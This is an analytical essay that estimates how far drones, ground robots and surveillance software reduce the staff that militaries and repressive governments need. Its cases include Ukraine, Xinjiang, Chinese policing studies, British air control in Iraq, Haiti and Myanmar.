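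Mykola Zinkevych, who commands the brigade's robot assault unit, NC13, said the robot was alone at the position. But an operator had to be ready to fire its gun at any hour. With a staffing factor of five, that post takes five people at peacetime hours, or two working twelve hours every day. People also had to service the robot about 22 times over 45 days. If three soldiers would otherwise have held the position (again an invented number), the robot took three people out of danger but may have saved hardly any labour.

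The same brigade announced in summer 2025 that it had captured a Russian position in the Kharkiv region without infantry. According to UNN's *First documented case*, which relies on the brigade's own channel, flying drones and explosive ground robots first attacked the fortifications. When another robot approached the ruined dugout, the Russians inside surrendered to avoid being blown up, and drones led them to the Ukrainian lines. Zinkevych later told CNN that his unit had taken the position without firing a shot. He may have meant only that no guns were fired, since the original account describes several explosions. He also claimed that this was the first such capture in history, which CNN says is hard to corroborate.

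Captures of this kind seem to be rare. More than a year later, NC13's deputy commander told Reuters that at least two prisoners had surrendered to the unit's robots, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*. After surrendering, the two Russians in the first case walked where the drones led them, because the alternative was probably death. We can learn little from the episode about what a robot could do with somebody who runs into a crowd or sits down.

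Robots can replace soldiers more easily in a raid, where nobody needs to stay. In August 2024 Ukrainian commandos crossed the Black Sea to attack the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, destroyed equipment and withdrew. In July 2026 a naval drone landed an armed robot there, and the robot engaged targets with no Ukrainian soldiers ashore. Bidochko's account of the 2026 raid comes from the brigade that carried it out.

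A much larger robot assault may have failed. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) describes Russian claims that 28 Ukrainian ground robots attacked near Lyman on 28 October. Eighteen reportedly carried anti-tank grenade launchers, two carried automatic grenade launchers, and eight were loaded with explosives. The Russians say they spotted the robots and destroyed them with drones. By 6 November Ukraine had not confirmed the attack, and it was unclear whether infantry had taken part. If the Russian account is accurate, armed robots are about as exposed to drones as the soldiers they replace, though an army can accept losing more of them.

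### Whether the armies got smaller

The Third Army Corps has the most ambitious target for replacing soldiers. Its commander, Andrii Biletskyi, told Reuters that he wants robots to replace about a third of its front-line troops by the end of 2026. This target applies only to the corps, not to the whole army, according to *Meanwhile in Ukraine*. УНІАН reports Biletskyi as saying that drones and robots could eventually replace up to 80 percent of the infantry at the line of contact, but never all of it, because people are more versatile. The remaining infantry would become an elite force for tasks that machines cannot do.

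Biletskyi is talking about people at the front, who are a small part of an army. Suppose a force of 10,000 has 1,500 infantry at the line of contact. Replacing a third of them with robots removes 500 people, or 5 percent of the force. If the robots need 300 operators, mechanics and drivers, the force shrinks by only 2 percent.

Many of the posts that robots fill were probably empty already. 24 Канал's *НРК до осени мають замінити 30% людей на фронті* (2026) reports that Biletskyi's deputy, Maksym Zhorin, expected robots to replace 30 percent of the corps' front-line soldiers by autumn, and adds that even this corps' brigades are below full strength. Livingstone's *‘We don’t have infantry’* (2026) reports that front-line units across the army often have only 50 to 60 percent of their authorised staff, and some have 30 percent. Analysts put the total shortfall at 300,000 people. A robot in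 a vacant post lets a unit do more with the people it has, without reducing their number.

Ukraine's Defence Forces are far larger than they were before the invasion. Ukraine had roughly 200,000 soldiers on active duty at the start of 2022, and it now has about a million people in its Defence Forces, which also include the National Guard and other services. Ukraine is therefore not an example of an army that shrank because it automated. But the growth does not show that machines fail to save labour, because mobilisation explains nearly all of it, and Ukraine might have needed even more people without machines.

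Drones have also created a large new workforce. Censor.NET's *About 60% of damage on front line is caused by drones* quotes Syrskyi as saying that each line battalion now has a drone company and each brigade a drone battalion. The first four of Ukraine's reorganised territorial defence brigades have two drone battalions and three infantry battalions. Ukraine also has a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces. In September 2026, it was forming its second new brigade in two months, according to *Second drone brigade in two months* (Stanovych, 2026).

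The Unmanned Systems Forces have about 2.5 percent of the armed forces' personnel but score 35 percent of hits on enemy targets, according to RFE/RL's Ukrainian service. Their share of hits is about fourteen times their share of personnel, but this does not mean that drones reduce the number of people needed by a factor of fourteen. The other 97.5 percent includes the infantry who stop Russians from reaching the drone crews, the cooks, medics and drivers who support the whole army, and the drone units in ordinary brigades.

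Killing, at least, seems to have shifted to machines on a large scale. Ukraine claims that drones killed or seriously wounded 33,988 Russians in March 2026, compared with 1,363 hit by artillery and other weapons, according to Babel's *Syrsky* (2026). Drones would then account for 96 percent of these casualties. Syrskyi's other estimate, that drones cause about 60 percent of the damage at the front and artillery 40 percent, may include damage to equipment and fortifications. Both figures come from the side that did the shooting, but in both, drones cause more harm than artillery.

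Russia has followed the same course. In early 2022 it had some company-sized drone units and only one larger drone regiment (Defence24, *Putin’s last chance?*). Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, says that Russia's drone units grew from 86,000 people at the beginning of 2026 to 114,000 by 1 May, with a target of 168,000 by the end of the year (Kyiv Independent, *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says*, 2026). In April, Syrskyi put the number at 101,000 and the target at 165,500 (Terajima, *Russia plans to increase its Unmanned Systems Forces to 165,500*, 2026).

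These estimates come from Russia's enemy, and Brovdi admits that part of the number may be false. In 24 Канал's *Россия планирует увеличить численность подразделений БпЛА до 168 тысяч*, he puts more weight on the growth of 28,000 people in four months. Some of them may not be flying drones, since a partisan group told the outlet that Russian commanders had moved recruits from a drone brigade called Varyag into the infantry. The brigade appears to exist, as Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) lists it among eight whose chain of command analysts have identified.

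Brovdi also says that Russia recruited about 115,400 soldiers from January to April. The growth of its drone units equals about a quarter of that number. Russia still needed the rest, apparently mostly to replace losses. Soldiers who move from the trenches to drone units face less danger, but they are still at risk because each side now also targets the other's drone operators. Ukraine said it attacked 26 percent more Russian drone pilots' positions in March than in February, according to Babel.

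### Thin lines and the people who slip through

Livingstone reports that in some sectors, at most 12 Ukrainian fighters hold five to ten kilometres of front. That is no more than 1.2 to 2.4 people per kilometre, far fewer than NATO planned for in the Cold War. If the whole 1,200-kilometre front were this thinly held, fewer than 3,000 infantry would hold it at any moment, or 0.3 percent of a force of a million. Other sectors must have more, but the infantry on a line defended with drones can be a very small part of the force. The 12 fighters also rely on drone crews, gunners, engineers who lay mines, and everybody who supplies them.

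The lines are thin mostly because Ukraine is short of soldiers. In January 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and two million men were avoiding mobilisation. If the Defence Forces number about a million, the absentees equal a fifth of them. Refusal on this scale might have broken an army that relied on infantry alone, and drones have probably helped Ukraine survive it. This partly supports the worry that machines make refusal less effective, although Ukraine still depends on the people who stayed.

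These lines have often stopped large attacks. The Third Army Corps says that on 19 March it defeated an attempted breakthrough by hundreds of soldiers and dozens of vehicles from seven directions without losing a position (УНІАН). By June it claimed to have stabilised a 150-kilometre front (Zakharchenko, *Ukraine's Third Army Corps Says It Halted Russian Advances*, 2026). *AFU repelled massive Russian assault near Lyman* (Censor.NET) describes another failed armoured attack, in which the corps' spokesman said the Russians lost a huge number of vehicles. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, considers Ukraine's drone advantage a likely reason Russian advances have stalled.

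Small groups are harder to stop. In September 2026 the same corps announced that it had retaken about 85 square kilometres near Lyman. Russian soldiers had infiltrated the area alone or in pairs and got behind Ukrainian units, according to Focus's *Без жодного піхотинця* (2026). By the end of the operation in October, the corps said it had recovered 277 square kilometres in all. The unit with perhaps the most experience of ground robots had failed to stop individual soldiers from crossing its line on foot, and it then used both people and machines to find and remove them.

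A drone can easily recognise a column of armour but may miss two men moving between ruined houses. Kirichenko argues that when small groups push into a town, soldiers have to go in to clear and hold it. Reuters found during its visit to NC13 that robots struggle with obstacles and cannot clear a trench or a building the way infantry can. Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert at RUSI, expects ground robots to have trouble holding territory and compares them to tanks without infantry. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, a former Ukrainian commander-in-chief, accepts that robots already take some people off the front line but says current technology cannot replace people there at scale.

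Despite their slogans, the commanders who use the robots disagree mostly about how many soldiers will remain at the front. Zinkevych argues that Ukraine will never outnumber Russia and so has to look for an advantage in technology. He can cite the position that one robot held for 45 days, but that does not show whether a long line of robots could hold. His own unit aims to replace a third of the infantry, and he told CNN that a human must always make the final decision to use a weapon. Biletskyi's figure of 80 percent is a forecast, and it would still leave a fifth of the infantry in place.

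Fedorov, whom Zelensky dismissed in July 2026, goes further. In September he launched "Army of Robots", a private initiative that aims for the first successful assault without infantry within 12 months, according to *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches 'Army of Robots' initiative* in The Indian Express. NC13 says it has already done this with other machines, so he presumably means an assault by humanoid robots, which are central to his plan. He is also founding a defence company, so he has a commercial reason to sound confident. The newspaper adds that even after the best-known robot assaults, soldiers had to go in to occupy the ground.

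It is hard to say how much the machines helped to hold the lines that held, because mines and artillery also helped, and so did Russia's loss of Starlink. The Kyiv Independent reported that in February 2026 Elon Musk agreed to disable the Starlink satellite terminals that Russian forces were using, which disrupted their command and their communication with drone crews. Ukraine mounts the same terminals on its own drones and ground robots, which is another weakness of remote control. By disabling them, a single foreign company could do Ukraine more damage than thousands of deserting soldiers.

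### What carries over to controlling civilians

The evidence from Ukraine on supply is the most applicable to controlling a country by force. A government whose opponents have drones or roadside bombs could send robots along dangerous routes, as Ukraine does, and expose far fewer people. This would reduce the danger to support staff much more than it would reduce the number of staff needed. A regime that faces little armed resistance would gain almost nothing from supply robots, because on safe roads a truck with one driver carries as much as dozens of robots.

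The ability to kill at a distance is only partly useful for controlling a population. Drone crews near the front can treat almost anything that moves as a target, because most civilians have left or are under pressure to leave. Censor.NET mentions that Ukrainian units were urging residents of the Lyman area to evacuate. A security force has to work among people who stay, most of whom are doing nothing it wants to stop. The methods that make a strip of land 15 to 20 kilometres deep deadly to enter would empty a city, so a ruler who wants the city to keep working could not use them for long. They could still protect a palace or close a border, where *denial*, or keeping people out, is enough.

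The war has hardly tested machines at dealing with residents. Nobody has published a count of houses searched, identity papers checked or disputes settled by robots, and the fighting has given armies little reason to use them for such work. The closest evidence is a handful of soldiers who surrendered to machines under threat of death. The evidence from Ukraine therefore doesn't justify setting the reduction factor above one for patrols among civilians, checkpoints, searches or arrests. For supply under fire, the number of people on the road can fall by up to a factor of ten where robots make 90 percent of the deliveries, but the reduction in total personnel is unknown and probably far smaller.

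## Measuring how many watchers surveillance technology replaces

Unlike a drone crew at the front, a government watching its own cities has to decide which of millions of people matter and then find out more about them.

According to a 2026 commentary in GeekWire, total surveillance used to require huge numbers of human informers, and AI removes that need by watching everyone "for pennies". In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compare six AI systems used by police, armies and other authorities, and likewise say that AI has dramatically reduced the labour needed for mass surveillance. They take this claim from earlier work and don't count staff themselves.

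To check it, we can divide watching into four stages:

- Collecting: recording where people go, whom they contact and what they say.
- Identifying: attaching a name to a face, a phone or a car.
- Choosing: deciding which of these people to pursue.
- Following up: visiting, questioning or arresting them.

Following up overlaps with arrest and investigation, but the other three stages determine how much of it there is.

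Machines can do most of the collecting, at least where people leave digital traces. Suppose a city has 10,000 cameras and one person can watch 20 screens. Watching them all around the clock takes 500 posts, or 2,500 people if each post needs five. If software picks out the important footage and 100 people check it, the reduction factor is 25. But hardly any city would have hired 2,500 people to watch screens. If it had employed 200 before, the factor is only two, though the city can also watch much more than it did.

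Identifying people is also easy to automate when the police already know whom they want. By 2022, Sfera, the face recognition payment system in the Moscow metro, had led to 141 people being detained for taking part in protests, according to Sania and colleagues. Police also arrested former protesters before large holidays, when no protest was under way. Officers still had to make the arrests, but without the software they would also have had to stand at the stations with photographs.

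### The Xinjiang data platform

The later stages are harder to automate. The best evidence on them is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a 2019 report on the app that connects officials in Xinjiang to the region's main surveillance database, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The group obtained a copy of the app and had the security company Cure53 reverse engineer it. Human Rights Watch could not log in or see the central system, so it learned what tasks officials received through the app but not how often they carried them out.

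The platform collects data from cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones and computers. It flags people who use a phone registered to somebody else, consume more electricity than normal or leave their home area without police permission. It then sends an official on an "investigative mission" to find out the reason and report back. The official may have to question relatives, search a phone or record bank details, vehicles and the use of any of 51 internet tools.

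The choosing stage was surprisingly crude. Much of the system seemed to consist of simple rules, such as investigating when a car's driver was not its registered owner. Such rules take no labour to apply, but they flag a huge number of harmless people, such as anyone who borrows a brother's car.

Officials also collected much of the data by hand, entering people's height, blood type and political affiliation into the app during home visits and street checks. According to Human Rights Watch, the region had sent 200,000 officials from government agencies, state companies and public institutions to visit and monitor residents since 2014. The broad count for Xinjiang, 7.7 people per 1,000 inhabitants, leaves these officials out. If all of them served at once, they would add 8.5 per 1,000 and more than double it. The addition is probably smaller, since officials may have taken turns and the visits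 also had other purposes.

One official complained that colleagues had worked so hard to meet the platform's requirements that their eyes were red. Human Rights Watch doubted that the authorities could sustain so many investigations indefinitely, though it expected them to automate more of the data collection. The app it examined dates from November 2017, and newer software may well require less typing.

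The app also monitors the officials, recording their location when they submit information, scoring their performance and letting supervisors check on them. Officials who fail to carry out the campaign risk detention themselves, especially those from ethnic minorities. So although the platform needs many people, it makes it harder for any of them to refuse quietly, for example by reporting a visit that never took place.

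### What happens to informers

Other accounts of China also describe surveillance that combines technology and people. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, describe digital technology merging with grassroots organisations. The political scientist Minxin Pei, in *The Sentinel State* (2024), stresses that China still relies on informers and local officials.

Replacing informers would save little labour, as the East German example showed. But replacing all of East Germany's informers with machines would have halved the number of people whose cooperation the state used.

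In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) considers it an important advantage for a dictator that digital surveillance depends less on large networks of human agents. These networks damage trust and economic growth, and the agents may become a threat to the ruler. Digital surveillance is also easier to hide.

However, machines are a poor substitute for some informers. A camera can record that five friends met for dinner, but an informer among them can report what they said. People also become careful once they know the state reads their messages. Many former residents of Xinjiang told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything substantial in their communications. More thorough phone monitoring may therefore increase a government's need for informers who hear conversations in person.

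### Police hiring after face recognition

Two statistical studies of China can help test whether surveillance technology reduces the number of police. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies had bought from face recognition companies. They compared these purchases with police recruitment and with 9,267 reports of protests, public demands and threats.

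The best direct evidence that surveillance technology saves police staff is that local police hiring was significantly lower one year after a department bought it. A larger share of new recruits went into desk jobs instead of patrol. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the technology replaces some patrol officers but requires more people to analyse its output.

The reduction in police could still be small compared with the whole force. In the study's data, the 344 prefectures (Chinese administrative areas) hired an average of only 59 police each per year. If China's 2.6 million police were spread evenly among them, each prefecture would have about 7,600. A prefecture that stopped hiring altogether would therefore have a force less than 1 percent smaller after a year than if it had kept hiring. The data probably omit many recruits, since 59 seems too few even to replace officers who retire,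 so the real effect could be larger. Some departments may also have hired less simply because they had spent the money on software.

Face recognition may save staff indirectly by preventing protests. This is hard to measure because local governments buy more of it after unrest, so the technology can be correlated with protest even if it prevents some. To get around this, Beraja and colleagues used weather conditions that make protests more likely. They tested whether those conditions had less effect on protests in prefectures that had already bought more face recognition.

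Where past purchases of AI by public security agencies were one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much prefectures typically differ), the effect of the weather was about a quarter weaker. Where the police had also bought more cameras, it was about half as strong. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by other agencies, such as hospitals and schools. These last two findings make it less likely that the result merely reflects better-run local governments, though purchases were not random and the basic estimate is only weakly significant.

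A government that faces fewer protests can keep fewer riot police in reserve. But Beraja and colleagues explicitly do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. The prefectures they studied also already had large police forces to act on what the software detected.

### Spending and arrests after digital surveillance

Xu studied an earlier generation of technology, China's Golden Shield Project, which gave local police population databases, identity checks in places such as hotels and train stations, and tools for monitoring the internet. If a blacklisted petitioner (someone known for taking complaints to higher authorities) books a ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. The system replaces the people who would have watched the station, but it also creates work for the officers who respond to its alerts.

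About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase of the project by 2005, ahead of the rest. Xu compared changes in public security spending in their counties with changes in counties elsewhere. One method gave an increase due to surveillance of 11.6 percent, which Xu treats as an upper bound, and another, which allows for earlier spending, gave a lower bound of 3.6 percent. The spending covers police, prosecutors and courts but excludes the project itself, which the central government mostly paid for. The increase therefore suggests that the local security apparatus had more work, though the figures do not separate wages from other costs.

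Later, 660 counties piloted street cameras in three waves. Xu found that the pilot counties each detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than the other counties, compared with an overall average of 0.13. Across 660 counties, that is about 63 more known prisoners a year. Arrests on this scale would occupy few officers, but the count leaves out unreported cases and visits and warnings that end without an arrest. The difference had disappeared by 2017, perhaps because the police had already arrested most of the dissidents or because people had learned to hide.

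Xu's finding that spending rose and Beraja and colleagues' finding that hiring fell could both be right. The studies cover different technologies and mostly different years, and a police force can spend more while hiring fewer patrol officers, especially if it replaces them with better-paid specialists. Neither study measures how many people the whole system employs, including the local officials who knock on doors.

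### What a 1 percent false-alarm rate costs

A simple calculation shows why even accurate software can create so much work. Suppose a government screens 10 million people for 10,000 opponents. Its software flags 99 percent of the opponents and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else:

- opponents flagged: 10,000 × 0.99 = 9,900
- other people flagged: 9,990,000 × 0.01 = 99,900
- total: 109,800.

Only 9 percent of the people flagged are opponents, because the population has 999 other people for each opponent. If officers spend four hours on each person flagged, following up one screening takes 439,200 hours, or about 250 officer-years at 1,750 working hours a year. A government that repeats the screening every month needs about 3,000 officers just to follow up the results.

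| False-alarm rate | Time per person flagged | People flagged | Officers needed for monthly screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 4 hours | 109,800 | 3,010 |
| 0.1 percent | 4 hours | 19,890 | 550 |
| 0.01 percent | 4 hours | 10,899 | 300 |
| none | 4 hours | 9,900 | 270 |
| 1 percent | 20 seconds | 109,800 | 4 |

Cutting false alarms to a tenth reduces the staff needed by a factor of about 5.5. Further improvements help less, because officers still have to follow up the 9,900 opponents. Software that flags people less readily usually also misses more of the people it is looking for.

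The monthly figures may be too high, because the software will often flag the same people again and officers can skip those they have already cleared. But a 1 percent false-alarm rate is optimistic for something as vague as political loyalty. The Xinjiang app treated avoiding the front door as suspicious, and far more than 1 percent of people must match at least one rule of that kind.

Investigations can also lead to further investigations. The app in Xinjiang told officials to look into people whose relatives had new phone numbers or foreign links. If every case produces a certain number of new ones on average, the total is:

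total cases = initial cases ÷ (1 − new cases per case)

If every two investigations lead to one more, the total doubles and the police need 6,000 officers instead of 3,000. If each investigation leads to at least one more, the work keeps growing until the police run out of people to investigate or decide to stop.

### Software that reads

Language models could reduce the work by reading messages and reports, transcribing calls and summarising video. If one of the four hours is spent reading files and writing up the case, and software does all of that, the number of officers needed falls from 3,010 to about 2,260. This is a reduction factor of only 1.3, because people still make the visits.

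The models would reduce the number of officers needed far more if they could recognise false alarms. If software read the messages of everyone flagged and correctly dismissed nine in ten of the innocent people, the number of officers would fall to about 550. But the same models could also read the messages of people nobody had monitored before, and find many more who seem suspicious. Officers could easily end up spending four hours investigating someone for a sarcastic joke about the president.

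Authorities already buy software for part of this work. Biometric Update reported in 2025 that US Customs and Border Protection tracks social media with commercial tools such as Babel and Fivecast Onyx. The outlet also reported that the agency's parent department had failed to fully disclose how it uses such systems, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the tools have replaced any analysts.

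### When a government ignores its mistakes

A ruler who does not mind punishing innocent people can skip most of the checking. Sania and colleagues cite investigative reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that recommended people in Gaza as military targets and had a reported error rate of 10 percent. Analysts reportedly spent only 20 seconds on each person, checking little more than whether the target was male. The Israeli military says its analysts verify whether targets meet legal criteria. Checking all 109,800 people in the example for 20 seconds each would take 610 hours, so four officers could do it every month.

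But the government then has to act against these people. In Detroit in 2023, six officers arrested Porcha Woodruff at her home after face recognition wrongly linked her to a robbery and carjacking, and she spent eleven hours in detention, according to Inquest's *Carceral AI is here. It’s time to fight back*. If six officers spend two hours on each arrest (the two hours are invented), arresting everyone flagged takes about 750 officer-years, three times as much labour as investigating them.

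Prisoners also need guards, including those jailed by mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a Tennessee woman whom police wrongly jailed for nearly six months. Detaining everyone flagged in the example would jail 1.1 percent of the population after a single screening, nine in ten of them wrongly.

A government that tolerates errors therefore saves staff only if punishing people takes little labour. Lavender's targets faced attack, so nobody had to arrest or guard them. A government can also punish people automatically by cancelling their train tickets or blocking their bank accounts. Xinjiang's platform works partly this way. Together with checkpoints, it forms what Human Rights Watch calls virtual fences, which keep some people from leaving their home area or entering public places. A computer can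 decide whom to stop, but somebody still has to intervene if a person climbs over the barrier.

### Saving staff or finding more work

Whether surveillance technology reduces the total size of a security force depends on how much a government chooses to follow up. Suppose a country of 10 million has a security force of 100,000, including 10,000 watchers who collect information, identify people and choose whom to pursue. If machines reduce the number of watchers to 1,000, the force needs 9,000 fewer people. But monthly screening with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would require about 3,000 more officers to follow up, so the force would shrink by only about 6,000. Weekly screening would require about 13,000 more officers, so the force would grow.

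The Chinese evidence fits both readings. The hiring data suggest that software probably has replaced some patrol officers, but Xinjiang also used its data platform to investigate people whom police would not previously have had time to notice. As with the American drones, cheaper surveillance may lead a government to do more of it.

An estimate of the smallest possible staff can assume a reduction factor of ten for the first three stages, which is generous, since none of these studies measured one directly. The factor for in-person follow-up should stay at one, meaning no reduction. With these factors, the net saving in the example is at most 9 percent of the force, and less if the government investigates more people than before.

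A ruler short of staff could investigate just 1,000 of the flagged people each month, which would take only 27 officers. If the officers picked names at random, they would find about 90 opponents a month and need more than nine years to find all 9,900. That pace might be enough against scattered critics, but it would give thousands of opponents years to organise.

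## Judging what force from the air can control

Visiting, questioning and arresting people takes so much labour that a ruler might prefer to threaten a population from the air. Governments have hoped for a century to control populations cheaply this way. Aircraft and armed drones are good at *denial*, which means keeping people out of an area, but it is much less clear that they can provide *control* over the people who live there.

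### Forbidding and commanding

A drone crew can close a road at night by attacking everything that moves on it. The crew doesn't need to know who anybody is, and people obey by staying away. Ukraine's thinly held front works largely like this.

Control means getting particular people to do particular things, such as opening a door, handing over a phone or paying a tax. The government has to know who received the order and whether they carried it out. It also needs punishments milder than bombing. If bombing is the only penalty, a shopkeeper who owes a small tax will probably flee, and neighbours who have already paid may flee with him.

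Threats from the air can still produce obedience if somebody on the ground passes them on. Suppose a government orders a village to give up 50 rifles by Friday or be bombed. If the headman goes from house to house collecting them, the government gets the rifles without sending an officer, but only because the headman did the police work. So in each case we should look at who stops cars, searches houses and collects money once the aircraft have gone.

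### British air control in Iraq

After a large uprising in 1920, Britain had roughly 100,000 British and Indian troops in Iraq, at a cost of tens of millions of pounds. It wanted to keep the country for much less, so in October 1922 it put the Royal Air Force in command of all British forces there, with eight squadrons of aircraft.

Britain had about thirty British and Indian infantry battalions in Iraq in early 1921, fewer than ten soon after the RAF took over, and none by the end of the decade. Its yearly military spending there fell from more than £20 million to a few million by the mid-1920s.

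The RAF mostly worked by ultimatum. It told a tribe to pay a fine, hand in rifles or give up a wanted man, and bombed the tribe's villages and livestock if the tribe refused. These ultimatums depended on people who knew the country. British political officers and advisers dealt with the sheikhs, while RAF intelligence officers, called special service officers, lived in the districts and told pilots which village belonged to whom.

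Local forces did much of the remaining work of controlling Iraq. Britain paid the Iraq Levies, who served under British officers and were increasingly drawn from the Assyrian minority, and it helped to build a new Iraqi army and police. The Levies, the army and the police each had several thousand men. If each had a round 5,000, together they had 5 men per 1,000 people in a population of about three million, almost the same as the narrow count for Xinjiang in 2017.

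Bombing alone was not enough against a determined opponent. The RAF repeatedly bombed the town of Sulaymaniyah, the base of the Kurdish leader Sheikh Mahmud, but ground troops still had to occupy it. Mahmud rebelled again years later.

Aircraft explain only part of the more than threefold reduction from thirty battalions to fewer than ten, because the uprising was over and Iraqi troops had taken over some of the work. As in India, the British were few mainly because other people filled the posts. Air control saved Britain a great deal of money and greatly reduced the number of British and Indian soldiers whose cooperation London needed, but it did so by making London more dependent on Iraqis.

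### Armed drones against Haiti's gangs

Haiti's government has used explosive drones since March 2025 in gang-controlled parts of the capital, Port-au-Prince. Human Rights Watch's *Haiti* (2026) counts at least 1,243 people killed and 738 injured in 141 operations up to 21 January 2026. The dead include at least 17 children, and 43 adults who reportedly did not belong to gangs. A task force set up by the prime minister flies the drones with support from Vectus Global, a private military company. Human Rights Watch knows of no other place where police operations have repeatedly used small drones armed with explosives.

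The task force increased its attacks from 29 operations between August and October to 57 in the following three months. Gangs still controlled 90 percent of Port-au-Prince in March 2026, according to UN figures in Hürriyet Daily News' *Civilians killed by Haiti gov’t drone strikes*.

The gang in the neighbourhood of Simon Pelé controls people in the full sense, as the drones cannot, because it can stop, search, punish and reward them one at a time. Residents told Human Rights Watch that gang members regularly search their phones, both at home and when they try to leave the area. Residents expect the gang to kill them if it suspects them of helping the police. Many poor families also depend on the gang for handouts.

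In September 2025 a drone exploded near a sports complex in Simon Pelé where the gang's leader was about to give presents to children for his birthday. It killed nine children and at least one other person who was not in the gang. People have kept handing out gifts at the complex since the attack.

By November 2026 the government was relying on ground forces as well. On 19 November police in armoured vehicles, together with the task force, raided Martissant, a district on the main road to the south and west of the country. They claimed to have killed at least 34 suspected gang members. Inquisitr's *Haiti police say Martissant raid killed at least 34 suspected gang members* (2026) cites reports of heavy gunfire and explosive drones, and describes the raid as the first significant operation there since gangs took over. The gangs had been charging tolls on the road and shooting at vehicles.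 It was not immediately clear whether the police now held the district.

A few days later, Haitian and UN-backed troops were carrying out a broad joint offensive, according to local media cited in Prensa Latina's *Haitian military and UN offensive against criminal groups* (2026). The drones may have weakened the gangs enough to make these operations possible. If the government's account is right, they have also killed at least one gang leader. Jamaica Observer's *Haitian gang leader killed as security forces intensify operations* (2026) reports that Mathias Saintil, who led a gang in the Cité Soleil slum, died during a series of operations that involved explosive drones. But after more than a year and a half of drone attacks, gangs still held much of the capital, and the government was using troops to try to take it back.

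### How rebel drones emptied the army's posts in Myanmar

Gangs in Haiti have tried to get armed drones too. Human Rights Watch heard of two failed tests in May 2025 but found no sign of widespread use. In Myanmar, the government's opponents have succeeded in getting armed drones.

Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021 and soon faced an armed uprising across much of the country. It had about 350,000 personnel, according to *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026). That is 6.5 per 1,000 in a population of about 54 million, similar to the narrow counts for Russia and East Germany, although those countries were at peace internally. The army also had jets and helicopters, which the rebels lacked.

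The rebels bought crop-spraying drones and used them to drop bombs. In *The war from the sky* (2025), ACLED, a group that records political violence around the world, dates the first reported attack to December 2021 and counts more than 2,100 rebel drone strikes at over 600 places by mid-2025. Such a drone cost about $3,000 in 2023. Arnold reports that the rebels probably dropped more than 20,000 bombs on army positions in their largest offensive, which began in October 2023. He cites a BBC estimate that the army had stable control of only 21 percent of the country by late 2024.

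Drones were one of several causes. Three experienced ethnic armies coordinated the offensive, and the army was already worn down. But control depends on checkpoints and outposts, and the rebels could do little against fortified ones with only small arms and home-made bombs. Drones let them bomb these positions from above, and the army increasingly withdrew to fortified towns and main roads.

With a staffing factor of five, a thousand guards can keep two people on duty at each of 100 small posts. Suppose that, once the other side has drones, a post needs ten people on duty to survive, because some must watch the sky, operate jammers and rescue the wounded. The thousand guards can then fill only 20 posts, and keeping all 100 open takes 5,000 guards.

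Equipment can reduce this burden. The army has installed jammers, which cut the radio link between a drone and its operator, at almost all its major bases. ACLED says the jammers have a range of up to 1,000 metres, and that one small rebel group went back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones to jamming. China also restricted sales of drones and parts, and the price of a farm drone roughly doubled. These measures have reduced the rebels' advantage. But even at its full range, a jammer covers only about three square kilometres, enough to protect a base or a bridge but not the villages around it.

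### Why the junta needed conscripts as well as drones

Myanmar's junta copied its opponents' use of drones. According to Arnold, it bought 2,000 to 3,000 farm drones from China in mid-2024, refitted them as bombers, and set up a directorate for drone warfare. The army was short of men and had begun conscription in February 2024, which suggests that drones could not stand in for the soldiers it needed.

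A June 2026 report by Radio Free Asia's Burmese service puts recruitment at up to 60,000 in 2025, compared with an average of about 10,000 a year since 2017. UA.News' *Myanmar ordered to strictly meet conscription quotas* cites a BBC estimate that the junta has conscripted about 100,000 people since early 2024. A headline from DVB's Burmese service gives more than 135,000. Burma News International's *Conscripts Make Up Over 70 Percent of Myanmar Junta's Frontline Troops* reports that 109 of the 152 people on one infantry battalion's leaked deployment list from July 2026 were conscripts. The other categories the article mentions account for 33 people, which leaves ten unexplained.

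The army has since regained important towns and roads. Myers (2026), in *Misreading Myanmar's War*, credits conscription and better drones, among other developments. Politics may have mattered more than either. China pressed two of the strongest ethnic armies into ceasefires, and a rebel commander quoted in The Straits Times' *Myanmar's pro-democracy revolution weakens five years on* said his side had to retreat because "we lost in politics". So we can't tell from Myanmar how much ground drones won by themselves.

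Myanmar's army has used air strikes and drones together with ground troops. Rebels near Mandalay withdrew from a township under heavy air strikes accompanied by ground troops, according to Mathieson's *No Letup in Myanmar’s Brutal Civil War*. In June 2026 the army was advancing on the town of Hpapun with drones and as many as 2,000 soldiers, according to Alo's *Prisilna mobilizacija! Love ljude na ulici, deci daju puške u ruke*, which relays a BBC report. DVB's *Hundreds of troops advance across Magway Region to recapture resistance-held oilfields* (2026) reported that in October the army sent hundreds of troops to retake oilfields in the Magway region.

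Infantry decided who held the town of Falam, near the Indian border, both times it changed hands. The rebels captured the last army base there with small arms, although jets bombed them continually during the siege and jammers kept their drones away. About a year later, government troops stormed the town and retook it.

Drones seem to replace some infantry in attacks. Rebel officials cited in Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses* (2026) said the army began using small attack drones near the Thai border in November 2026 after heavy infantry losses. Thailand had also complained about stray artillery shells, which gave the army a second reason to switch. Without drones, it might have needed even more conscripts.

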